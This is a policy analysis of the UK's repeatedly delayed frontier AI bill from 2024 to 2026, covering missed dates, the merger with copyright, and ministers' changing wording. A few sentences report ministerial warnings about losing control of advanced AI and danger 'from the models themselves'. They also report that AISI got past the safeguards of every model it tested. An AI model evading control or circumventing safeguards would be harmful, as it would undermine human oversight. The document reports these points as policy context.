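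The company in the example may also show AISI nothing. Viscount Colville of Culross told the Lords in July 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 that March without the safety card it had promised at Bletchley, which was supposed to explain how it had tested the model. Google published one in April. A company's own government can also press it not to share its models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. While the request stood, the company could have followed it without breaking any British rule.

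Under the stronger form of the narrow bill, with compulsory testing, the company would first have to find out whether it was covered. Both foreign thresholds would cover it, but no British threshold was ever announced, and the company could argue that its model was a current system rather than a future one.

If the law did apply, the company could hand over the model on 31 May unless there was a minimum notice period. AISI would then need until 21 June to repeat its three-week test. Ministers could have delayed the launch until the test was finished, let it go ahead on time, or required the company to submit the model by 11 May. The reported design included none of these rules. It also left open whether AISI would receive the finished model or an earlier version, and whether its staff could examine the model with the safeguards switched off.

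Suppose the law made the launch wait, and the company released the model on 1 June anyway. Its British revenue is $100 million a year, so a three-week delay would cost it less than $6 million even if it sold nothing else there in the meantime. A penalty of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would be cheaper than waiting if the delay cost the company more than $1 million. A fine at the EU's maximum of 3% would be $60 million, which should make the company wait. But that is more than seven months of British revenue, and the risk of such a fine might lead the company not to launch in Britain at all. Constantin reported Jonathan Reynolds worrying about a similar loss of access in December 2026.

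The case is hardest if the company does submit the model and AISI finds the same flaw in the safeguards. The company would then have done everything the press reports said the bill required. It could still have launched the model unless the bill also gave somebody the power to stop the release, or the flaw broke a limit the company had set for itself.

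## When was the bill due, and how did each date slip?

Ministers in Keir Starmer's government gave dates for a public consultation on the new rules and for the bill itself, and missed all of them. By 6 December 2026 they had not introduced a bill, and they do not appear to have published a consultation on rules for frontier AI developers. The consultation was meant to come first, so its delay alone made some of the dates for the bill impossible to meet.

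The table covers July 2024 to Starmer's departure in the summer of 2026. It includes several press reports because ministers often declined to give a date in public.

| Date | Who spoke | Promise, and for when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | The King, reading the government's words | Bill: ministers would "seek to establish" legislation; no date | No bill in that session |
| 26 July 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Consultation: "shortly" | None in 2024 |
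| 14 October 2024 | Feryal Clark, junior technology minister | Consultation: "shortly", before proposals went to Parliament | None in 2024 |
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle | Bill: 2025 | No bill in 2025 |
| December 2024 | Unnamed source, in a press report of February 2025 | Bill: a text ready before Christmas | Ministers did not publish it |
| 10 February 2025 | Patrick Vallance, science minister | Consultation: engagement "in due course" | No launch date followed |
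| Late February 2025 | Press reports | Bill: summer 2025 at the earliest | No bill that summer |
| 29 April 2025 | Vallance | Consultation: "later this year" | None in 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Guardian | Bill: the next session of Parliament | The session opened in May 2026 with no AI bill planned |
| 25 June 2025 | Chris Bryant, telecoms minister | Bill: "as soon as we have legislative proposals" | Ministers published no proposals |
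| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | Consultation: in preparation; no date | None that autumn |
| 17 November 2025 | A minister in the House of Lords | No timing for a bill or a consultation | Neither appeared |
| Early March 2026 | Officials, through the Financial Times | Bill: not in the May King's Speech, perhaps 2027 | Correct about the speech |
| 13 May 2026 | The King | No AI bill | Ministers announced no later date |
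| 4 June 2026 | Baroness Lloyd of Effra, technology minister | No date for a bill or a consultation | Starmer left office that summer with neither published |

### The consultation

On 25 July 2024 Feryal Clark told MPs in a written answer that the government would consult publicly on the details before introducing legislation. The next day, in a government written statement, Kyle promised to "shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals". The statement was mainly about using AI for economic growth, and Kyle argued that the law would help growth by ending regulatory uncertainty for developers.

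Kyle wrote as if the proposals already existed, and although "shortly" has no fixed meaning in Whitehall, a reader in July 2024 could reasonably have expected to see them by the end of the year. Clark used the same word on 14 October, 80 days later. She promised a "full public consultation" to improve the proposals before ministers presented them to Parliament.

By February 2025 ministers had dropped the word "shortly". Vallance told the Lords on 10 February that the government remained committed to legislation, according to the Hansard extract on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. But ministers were still refining their proposals and would engage with people on them "in due course", which set no date.

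The government gave its only real deadline for the consultation on 29 April 2025. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for AI legislation, asked whether it would introduce a cross-sector law that year. Vallance replied, "We will launch a consultation later this year" (transcript also on Parallel Parliament). Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, said the uncertainty was a real challenge for everyone affected, and asked about the law's scope, timing and purpose. Vallance offered "an indication of the scope" but did not address the timing.

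Vallance's answer to Holmes also changed the bill's timetable. Less than six months after Kyle had named 2025 as the year for legislation, Vallance gave it as the year for the consultation, and he did not acknowledge the change.

Holmes tried again on 21 July, five days short of a year after Kyle's written statement. This time he asked directly when the consultation would appear and when a bill would follow. Vallance replied that the government was preparing a consultation and would update Parliament in due course, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. Holmes said he had hoped to read the consultation that summer.

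Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance why the government was not acting with more urgency. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent but thought it "very wrong to try to rush". Later in the exchange he warned that a rushed consultation would produce bad rules. That is a fair argument for giving people enough time to respond, but a weaker explanation for delaying the consultation by a year, since consulting is how a government finds out what is wrong with its proposals.

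Holmes said in Computer Weekly that there was "no bill and no consultation as we head into the summer break". If Vallance's April deadline still held, only the autumn and December were left.

Kyle moved to another department in September, and City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* said that the government he had served for a year had apparently not even published a consultation. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, had sought a date from his department in a written question about "the regulation of frontier AI systems". She quoted the reply in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). It described the help departments were giving regulators but gave no date, and the part she quoted did not mention a consultation.

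On 17 November 2025, Holmes raised the subject again in the Lords. The minister who answered promised to keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Vallance had said in July that a consultation "will be launched", but the minister's answer did not clearly promise one, and none had been launched by the end of the year.

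The next person to ask directly was Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, who asked Baroness Lloyd for the launch date in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026. Lloyd defended the use of existing regulators and praised AISI, but Parallel Parliament (2026) records no date in her reply.

While the consultation on binding the largest developers was still pending, the government consulted the public on other questions about AI. One consultation, on copyright, closed in February 2025. Another concerned the AI Growth Lab, a plan to let companies test AI products with some existing rules relaxed. Kanishka Narayan told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the Growth Lab consultation had asked which rights should be off limits, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

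### The bill and the missed year

Kyle made his firmest promise about the bill at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. Reports differ slightly on the timing he promised, which affects how late the bill is. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reposted part of the newspaper's story, reported that he promised legislation "in the next year" and a bill before MPs "in the current parliament". The law firm Linklaters, in its briefing *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*, understood that he would table the legislation "next year". Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current parliamentary session.

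The parliament could run until 2029, but the session would end before the next King's Speech. In all of these versions, though, Kyle had promised legislation either within 12 months or by the end of 2025.

He may have had a draft by then, though press sources contradicted each other. Computing reported that the source who described a bill as ready before Christmas also said ministers were reluctant to introduce it. Nobody in government confirmed on the record that a draft existed. The December date is therefore the least well supported in the chronology, and it refers to when officials had finished writing the bill, not to a public promise to introduce it.

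In public, ministers kept restating the commitment without the year. A written answer of 15 January 2025 described the binding requirements and the permanent role planned for AISI, but gave no date for either. A few weeks later, in a statement on AI and cyber security, the government again promised binding requirements for a handful of companies, according to Parallel Parliament. The government called the legislation "highly targeted" but did not say when it would come.

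The first reported postponement came in late February. Computing reported that the bill had been delayed by six months and would not appear before the summer, because ministers feared the reaction of the new Trump administration. It also said the bill had been expected shortly after the 2024 election, so this was already a second timetable. Since summer was only the earliest possible date, a bill introduced in December 2025 would have been consistent with both the Computing report and Kyle's promise.

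Kyle's timetable for a bill in 2025 was tight when he announced it, but possible, depending on how long the consultation took. The Conservative government had replied to the consultation on its 2023 white paper just over ten months after publishing the paper. At that pace, a consultation that opened at Christmas 2024 would have ended with a government reply in early November 2025, leaving several weeks to introduce a bill that year.

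A quicker process might have allowed 12 weeks for comments and 12 for the government's reply, but it would have had to start by mid-July to finish by 31 December 2025. On 21 July, Vallance said the consultation was still in preparation, having just ruled out hurrying it. In effect, this meant there would be no bill that year unless ministers skipped the consultation or rushed it after all.

By then the press had already reported a longer delay. In June 2025, when Kyle gave up the narrow bill for the comprehensive one, the Guardian reported that the new bill would wait for the next session of Parliament. Unlike February's postponement of the small bill, this delay was for a larger bill that ministers would need to design.

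It also left the promise without a date. Nobody outside government knew when the next session would begin, because ministers choose when to end the current one. Sessions usually last about a year, but this one ran from July 2024 to 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), so the next session turned out to be almost a year away.

On 25 June 2025, Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, was asked in the Commons when the government would bring forward its proposals on AI. He said it would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI". He probably meant this as a light way of dodging the question, but taken literally, it meant that the government did not have the proposals Kyle had offered to consult on eleven months earlier.

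Vallance is also often quoted as saying that there was "no bill at the moment", but the date of that remark is uncertain. It does not appear in the Hansard records of his exchanges with Holmes on 29 April and 21 July 2025, and reposts that give it a later date are poor evidence of when the policy changed. In the July exchange he said the government was "now looking at an AI Bill that would go across" the fields of existing regulators. The government may not have had a text at that point, but his words suggest that he still expected to write one.

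In November the minister in the Lords would not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", on the grounds that governments do not speculate about the contents of future sessions. Ministers give this standard reply even about bills they fully intend to introduce. The minister went further on copyright, saying it was premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation while talks with peers and the creative industries continued. Since the comprehensive bill was supposed to cover copyright too, the rules for frontier developers now had to wait for those talks.

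A shortage of parliamentary time cannot fully explain the missed session. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that same month, sixteen months after announcing it in the 2024 King's Speech. That bill was also slow, but it had a name, a text and a place in the legislative programme from early on.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

By February 2026 there were signs that the AI bill would not be in the next programme. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which had been one of the two parts of the narrow bill. Narayan replied that he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though he would keep the question under review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published his evidence in an uncorrected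 transcript.

Onwurah also asked about a review of the gaps in AI regulation, which MPs had first requested in 2023. Liz Kendall had promised Onwurah's committee appropriate legislation to fill any gaps. Narayan had not seen a single overall review. He explained that ministers looked for gaps one harm at a time, such as chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. This approach can lead to useful amendments to other laws, but there is no obvious point at which the government must produce a bill on frontier models.

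In early March the Financial Times reported that officials no longer expected an AI bill in the King's Speech. PYMNTS's *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (2026) summarised the story, which was mostly about copyright, and added that any changes to the law might slip into 2027. Officials expected to use the time to gather more evidence on copyright, but nobody quoted in the summary suggested that the rules for frontier developers needed more evidence too.

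The officials were right about the King's Speech, which set out the government's plans on 13 May 2026 without mentioning artificial intelligence. The contents page of the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the official document with the text and briefing notes, lists 37 bills, including three drafts, and none is an AI bill. Starmer's introduction to the document also leaves out AI, whereas in 2024 both the speech and his introduction had at least mentioned it.

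Joe Jones, research director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the bill "conspicuously absent" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). He pointed out that the Labour government had repeatedly committed to some form of new AI legislation.

AI appears in the notes on other bills. Under the Regulating for Growth Bill, ministers could temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, and the Prime Minister's Office named AI as one field where they might do this. If a trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent. The notes include a promise of safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights during the trials. These powers concern the use of AI products in sectors with existing rules and would place no duty on a company training a frontier model.

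The notes on the cyber bill describe Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's tests found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model previously assessed". Ministers used this finding to argue for stronger defences at hospitals, data centres and other essential services. The finding could equally have supported a duty on developers to submit such models for testing, which had apparently been part of the narrow bill, but ministers did not propose one.

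Peers raised the omission again in the debate on 4 June. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, reminded Lloyd that almost two years had passed since the commitment to bind developers, and asked her why the government had dropped it. Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Taylor of Warwick asked when a bill was likely. According to Parallel Parliament, Lloyd answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

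Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked Lloyd again why the policy had changed, but he wrongly described the original commitment as one to legislate across all sectors. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules only for a handful of developers, and his mistake made the question easier to answer. Lloyd replied that regulators understood their own sectors. That is a reason not to have one AI law for banks, hospitals and courts, but it does not explain what had happened to the law for those developers, whose models no sector regulator is responsible for.

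That debate is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's later report that Starmer's government had been working on compulsory testing before release. When Alexander asked Lloyd about such testing, Lloyd described AISI's close collaboration with the companies. The work may have begun after 4 June, or ministers may not have been ready to announce it. Lloyd's statement that *most* systems belonged with existing regulators left room for an exception at the frontier. Starmer's government published no draft and opened no consultation before he left office, so the work lapsed as far as Parliament could see. The public evidence does not show how much of a bill officials had written.

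### How late each promise was

The delays below are measured up to 6 December 2026. Where a minister or press report gave a period rather than an exact date, the delay is counted from the last day of that period, the reading most favourable to the government.

| Promise or report | Last date that would have met it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation "shortly" (July and October 2024) | 31 December 2024, on a generous reading | 23 months |
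| Consultation "later this year" (April 2025) | 31 December 2025 | 11 months |
| Bill ready before Christmas (reported February 2025) | 24 December 2024 | 23 months |
| Bill "in the next year" (November 2024) | 6 November 2025 | 13 months |
| Bill in 2025 (same speech, other reports) | 31 December 2025 | 11 months |
| Bill in summer 2025 at the earliest (February 2025) | 31 August 2025, if ministers had used the first opportunity | 15 months |
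| Bill in the 2024–26 session (November 2024) | 29 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Bill in the next session (June 2025) | No fixed date; the session began on 13 May 2026 | Almost 7 months since it began |

How late the consultation was depends on how soon "shortly" meant. Counted from the day Kyle used the word, the wait had lasted 863 days, or more than 28 months. Summer 2025 was not a firm deadline either, because the report gave it only as the earliest date and ministers had not publicly promised to meet it.

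The date in the last row is the only one that ministers could still have met in December 2026, by adding a bill mid-session. They would have had to skip a consultation or run one very quickly. If the government had launched a consultation on the last day allowed by Vallance's April 2025 promise and moved at the Conservatives' pace, it would not have replied until November 2026. So even if Vallance had kept his word, the bill could still have come after Starmer left office.

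## How did the bill become tied to the copyright dispute?

Labour's manifesto promise was about the safety of the most powerful models, and neither part of the narrow bill that Peter Kyle described to MPs in December 2024 dealt with copyright. Six months later he replaced that plan with a bill that would also settle the long copyright dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

Developers train their AI models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright and often without a licence. Writers, musicians and publishers want a say over this use and payment for it. Developers complain that British copyright law is hard to navigate and that this affects investment, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024). In the consultation, which opened on 17 December 2024, the government preferred an opt-out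 system that would let developers train on protected works unless the owners objected. Creators replied that this put the burden of objecting on them. Only 3% of the more than 10,000 respondents backed the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

### Clark's remark

The first sign of a link came at Labour's conference in September 2024. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify how developers could use copyrighted material, and suggested that a consultation might begin in October. Taylor Wessing reported that she later corrected this, saying that the government was holding round tables with AI companies and creators, and that any agreement might lead to a change in existing law or to a new one.

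Clark did not say that the new law would be the frontier AI bill, but that was the only law on AI developers the government had announced. Publishers had already linked the bill to copyright. At the same conference, their trade body held a panel on how a Labour AI bill could "save creativity". Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times told the panel that the bill would be crucial and that copyright law was "clearly crucial to that as well", according to the News Media Association's *Intellectual Property Rights Must Sit At Heart Of Global AI Discussion* (2024).

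Clark's hope for a solution by the end of the year was optimistic, because the Conservatives had already failed twice. According to Wiggin's *Copyright and Generative AI*, they first planned to let developers copy protected works for commercial training, then dropped that plan and asked the two sides to agree a code of practice, which they abandoned in February 2024. Gill Dennis, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Good news’ as copyright and AI stand-off to end within months*, thought Clark's timetable ambitious because months of talks had produced no voluntary agreement.

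By December some lawyers expected the bill to cover copyright as well as safety. In *UK lawmakers make a push on AI copyright questions* (Krupa and Kumar, 2024), a partner at Taylor Wessing said that "initially it was thought this would focus on safety aspects", but that the bill now seemed likely to deal with training data as well. Kyle had promised that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", and when he described the narrow bill to MPs the next day, he gave no sign that it would include copyright.

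### Why Kyle needed a later bill

Kyle probably changed his mind because of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a measure on the use of data in business and public services. Peers kept adding a duty on developers to disclose which copyright works they had used, and the Commons kept removing it. On 22 May 2025 he asked MPs to reject the latest version. He objected that it gave ministers powers without any means of enforcement, and that the bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright".

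Kyle had to offer something in return, so he promised a future law. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records him promising "a comprehensive set of legislative measures", drafted with both sectors. He also regretted naming a preferred option, because it had made him appear to take a side. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, thought a future law would come too late to protect creative workers' livelihoods. Bayo Alaba, a Labour MP, asked when Kyle would bring forward "the promised AI and IP Bill". Kyle did not object to the name, but said he did not control the timing.

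"Comprehensive" here meant a full settlement of the copyright question, including transparency and licensing. By the time the Guardian reported on the comprehensive bill in June, the word also covered the safety of AI models. The data bill passed that month without the duty peers had sought. As a compromise, ministers agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of their options' economic effects by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*.

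### Was merging them sensible?

The best argument for a single bill is that ministers could hardly have kept copyright out of a separate AI bill. The data bill mentioned neither AI nor copyright, as Kyle pointed out when he challenged an MP to read out a clause that did, yet peers spent months trying to add both. A bill about AI developers would have been easier to amend in this way. By including a copyright settlement from the start, the government could at least have made its own proposals the basis for the debate.

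AI safety and copyright also overlap. James Frith, a Labour MP, suggested in the May debate that transparency should be a condition of all AI development, not just a matter for copyright law. With a record of what went into a model, a novelist could see whether the developer had copied her books, and a safety tester might be able to see whether the model had learned from papers on dangerous viruses. With a single bill, companies deciding whether to invest in Britain would also have learned all their new obligations at once.

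A merged bill would also have needed only one place in a crowded parliamentary programme instead of two. It would have had the backing of the creative industries, which have far more famous supporters than AI safety does. In his speech in May, Kyle paid tribute to Sir Elton John, Kate Bush and Sir Ian McKellen.

But these supporters wanted the copyright half of the bill. When Chris Bryant gave no date for AI legislation in June 2025, the MP who had asked for one followed up with a question about licences for creative work. In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, only the Liberal Democrat spokesperson brought up safety. Musicians and publishers had no particular reason to defend compulsory testing if ministers had to trade it away.

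The first argument against merging safety and copyright in one bill is that more remained to be decided on copyright. On Kyle's own account, the safety half put into law what the companies had already accepted. The copyright half had to determine who could use whose work and who would pay, and both sides had shown that they could block an answer they disliked. Broadcast's *Culture secretary emphasises ‘if it doesn’t work for the creative sector’* reported that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had promised the creative sector in 2025 that if the law "doesn't work for the creative sector, it won't work for us". That promise was reasonable for copyright, but once the two subjects shared a bill, it also gave the creative industries something close to a veto over when Britain regulated frontier models.

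Combining safety and copyright also brought the bill more opponents, because copyright rules affect anyone who trains a model, including small British firms with no frontier model to test, while the safety rules would have applied to a handful of very large companies. It also tied the bill to a court case, though no safety rule depended on the outcome. Simmons & Simmons' *Navigating Copyright in the Age of AI* expected ministers to deal with copyright in a new AI bill in July 2026, probably after the judgment in a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the AI company Stability AI.

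On balance, merging copyright into the AI bill looks like a mistake, because a government that puts copyright in its own bill has to finish its copyright policy before it can publish any of the bill. Peers might well have tried to attach copyright to a narrow bill, but the Commons could have voted their amendments down, as it had just done several times. The merger doesn't explain the whole delay, though, since the narrow bill was already late by June 2025 for other reasons and might not have appeared on its own either.

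### Copyright moved a little, and safety did not

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and tried to start again. She accepted that creators were right to expect payment for their work, according to Complete Music Update (2025). By December the government had four expert working groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators, according to its progress statement to the UK Parliament.

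The report came out on the day it was due, 18 March 2026. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered the four options from the consultation along with some alternatives, and Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, and ministers had nothing to put in its place. Her statement, in UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), lists what they would do next:

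- consult in the summer on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance
- set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- review the ways creators can control their work online, including what developers disclose about training data
- start a working group on licensing for independent creators

None of these is a bill, and the statement does not mention duties on frontier developers, though it ends with a hope that Britain will be the place to go for "safe, responsible AI". Ministers had put the safety rules into a bill with copyright, and now had no copyright proposal to legislate for. They could have introduced the safety rules alone, but the King's Speech two months later included neither safety rules nor copyright legislation.

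Peers failed to get their disclosure duty, but they forced the government to accept a deadline, set in an act of Parliament, for publishing its thinking on copyright. The government met it. No law set a similar deadline for the rules on frontier models, so ministers could delay them without breaking any law.

Andy Burnham's government has taken much the same approach. More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the government agreed to consider such a duty but said it would not change copyright law "unless it is confident" that the changes are workable and support both sectors and the wider economy. Given the failures since 2023, that condition is hard to meet.

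It was also unclear who was in charge of AI and copyright. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported in July that Kanishka Narayan's new job description left out intellectual property. On 13 October Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister and department were now responsible. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would launch the consultation on digital replicas, which had been due that summer.

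### Narayan's argument that copyright already bans frontier AI

Copyright had been a reason to put the safety rules in a larger bill in 2025, but by September 2026 Narayan was using it as a reason to have no bill. He told a Politico event during Labour's conference that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain using the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He added that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026).

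Dinenage had already made the legal point in the Commons in May 2025, when she said that commercial training on British copyright work was illegal, though she did not specify that this meant training without permission. Kyle replied that the law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose". The question of permission matters a good deal to Narayan's argument, however. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has a licence to use. Licensing enough material to build a frontier model would be difficult and expensive, but that is a commercial obstacle that a rich company might overcome.

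Buyers explained that infringing copyright by training without licences is unlikely to be a criminal offence, and that the owners of the copied works generally enforce their rights through civil claims. A publisher that sues might be content with a licence fee. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading British case on training with protected material, so the courts have yet to test this.

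Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law because it doesn't address how dangerous a model is. A company with all the right licences could lawfully train a model that helps people make biological weapons, while a company that trained a harmless poetry generator on poems it had not paid for could be sued. Copyright law would not require either company to test its model, show it to AISI or report an accident.

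The government was also trying to remove both obstacles Narayan relied on. Ministers still hoped for a copyright settlement that let AI companies grow, and in March Kendall had announced a £500 million unit to build new British AI businesses. Narayan himself wanted enough computing power for "a minimal level of sovereign capability". Breese cites official estimates that data centre capacity was 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and would reach 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. If these plans succeed, the supposed ban will disappear, and Britain will still have no law on frontier models.

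Even a complete ban on training in Britain would miss nearly all the models people in Britain use. *Permission to Learn*, by the think tank Onward, found that developers choose countries with more permissive copyright laws, such as the United States, Japan and Singapore, and that none of the most prominent language models was trained in the UK. Getty's case against Stability AI shows how little British copyright law can do about models trained abroad. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also argued that the finished model infringed its copyright, but the High Court rejected that in 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win might make some foreign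 models riskier to offer in Britain, but it would not require developers to test them for safety.

Kyle admitted in May 2025 that Britain lacked "extraterritorial reach" over companies that scraped creative work abroad. The copyright amendments that peers proposed in December 2024 would have partly solved this problem by covering AI services marketed in the UK, as Krupa and Kumar reported. Rules on frontier safety could also cover services marketed in the UK, but Parliament would have to pass a bill to create them.

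## How did ministers' statements about AI regulation change under Starmer?

For about a year after the 2024 election, Keir Starmer's ministers kept promising a law to bind frontier AI developers. By the end of 2025 they promised only to act where existing laws fell short, though none had announced a change of policy. They talked increasingly about growth, but also gave some grave warnings about what AI might do.

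The table sorts their main statements by whether the speaker committed the government to a law, to considering one, or to neither.

| Date | Speaker | Words used | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Peter Kyle | "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" | A law |
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle | The voluntary code was "working, it's a good code", but should be legally binding | A law |
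| 21 November 2024 | Patrick Vallance | "we have committed to introducing new, binding requirements" | A law |
| 13 January 2025 | Starmer | "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it" | Considering one; he assumed regulation would come, but named no law |
| 3 February 2025 | Kyle | "we will deliver on our manifesto commitment" | A law |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle | Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" | Neither |
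| Summer 2025 | Vallance | "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" | A law |
| 3 December 2025 | Liz Kendall | "specific areas where we may need to act" | Considering one |
| 18 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | "AI is already regulated in the UK" | Considering one, if existing laws were not enough |
| 19 January 2026 | Narayan | The government "does not speculate on legislation" | Neither |
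| 8 July 2026 | Kendall | Lawmaking on technology was "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow" | Neither |
| 16 July 2026 | A minister in the House of Lords | "we will legislate where we need to" | Considering one |

In summer 2025 Vallance repeated word for word a sentence Kyle had used a year earlier, as Sarah Olney pointed out in PoliticsHome. By then Kyle had replaced the narrow bill with a comprehensive one, so the sentence referred to a different bill.

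### The first six months

In opposition, Kyle had treated delay itself as a danger. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records that in February 2024 he asked Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe". He told her that the United States and the European Union had already made developers report on frontier models.

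Once in office, he argued for the law more gently. He did not accuse any company of breaking its commitments when he spoke at the Financial Times conference in November 2024. He praised the voluntary code that the bill would make binding and promised AISI "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot.

Two weeks later Vallance presented the law as a way to encourage people to use AI. He told the Lords that trust was "a prerequisite for adopting AI" and that the government had therefore committed to binding requirements. He added that companies lacked the certainty they needed to progress. He also described the plan as closer to the American approach than the European one, because it left the use of AI in each sector to existing regulators.

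Vallance called the existential threat from AI "hotly debated" and quoted scientists on both sides, including Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought such fears "preposterously ridiculous". A team of officials would monitor whether AI might one day cause harm autonomously.

In its formal January 2025 reply to a report by MPs, the government still agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

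That same month, in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) promised that regulation would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation". He told frontier companies that he wanted Britain to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world", but did not mention his manifesto's promise to bind them. In a newspaper article before the speech he had gone slightly further, writing that Britain would test AI "long before we regulate", as Guardian Nigeria's *British PM vows AI will usher in ‘golden age’* reported.

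Starmer also told his audience to be "in absolutely no doubt" that the government would make AI safe. His examples were AISI and an international testing exercise, neither of which imposed duties on developers. He criticised the Conservatives for concentrating on safety and leaving the rest to the market, but he sounded much like them on the timing of regulation. In spring 2024, Donelan had told MPs that her government would "not rush to legislate" and would first "grip the risks and better understand them", according to Parallel Parliament. Labour had accused her of acting too slowly.

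Starmer's speech did not cancel the bill, since a government can prepare a law while it tests models. Three weeks later, Kyle (2025) gave Parliament the plainest commitment of the period when he promised, in a statement on cyber security, to deliver on the manifesto.

### From Safety to Security

Eleven days after that statement, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, which was to study AI's role in chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control. He said the institute would not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination" or look into freedom of speech.

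Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In a video report, he told Brooksl that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

Some of the institute's work did change. It gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models that anyone can download. He ruled out work on bias and discrimination, which had been among Labour's main reasons for regulating AI when Lucy Powell proposed licences in 2023. In a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other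 government programmes would deal with bias.

The renaming gave AISI no new legal powers. It also showed why the promised law mattered: Kyle had told MPs in December that he wanted to put the institute's objectives beyond the reach of ministers, but ten weeks later he changed its name and gave it new instructions in a single speech.

In the speech, Kyle gave the gravest warning of any of these ministers, saying that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he said danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He had test results to support his concern. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and AISI had found a way past the safeguards of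 every model it tested.

After the warning, he reassured companies that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation", but he did not promise to legislate. Earlier in the speech he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and looked forward to new jobs and lower taxes.

Kyle may have left out the law because the foreign defence officials in his audience had little reason to care about a British bill. But his letter to Onwurah ten days later, which repeated the warning about the models themselves, also left out binding requirements and a statutory footing for AISI, even though her committee would have been one of the first to examine them.

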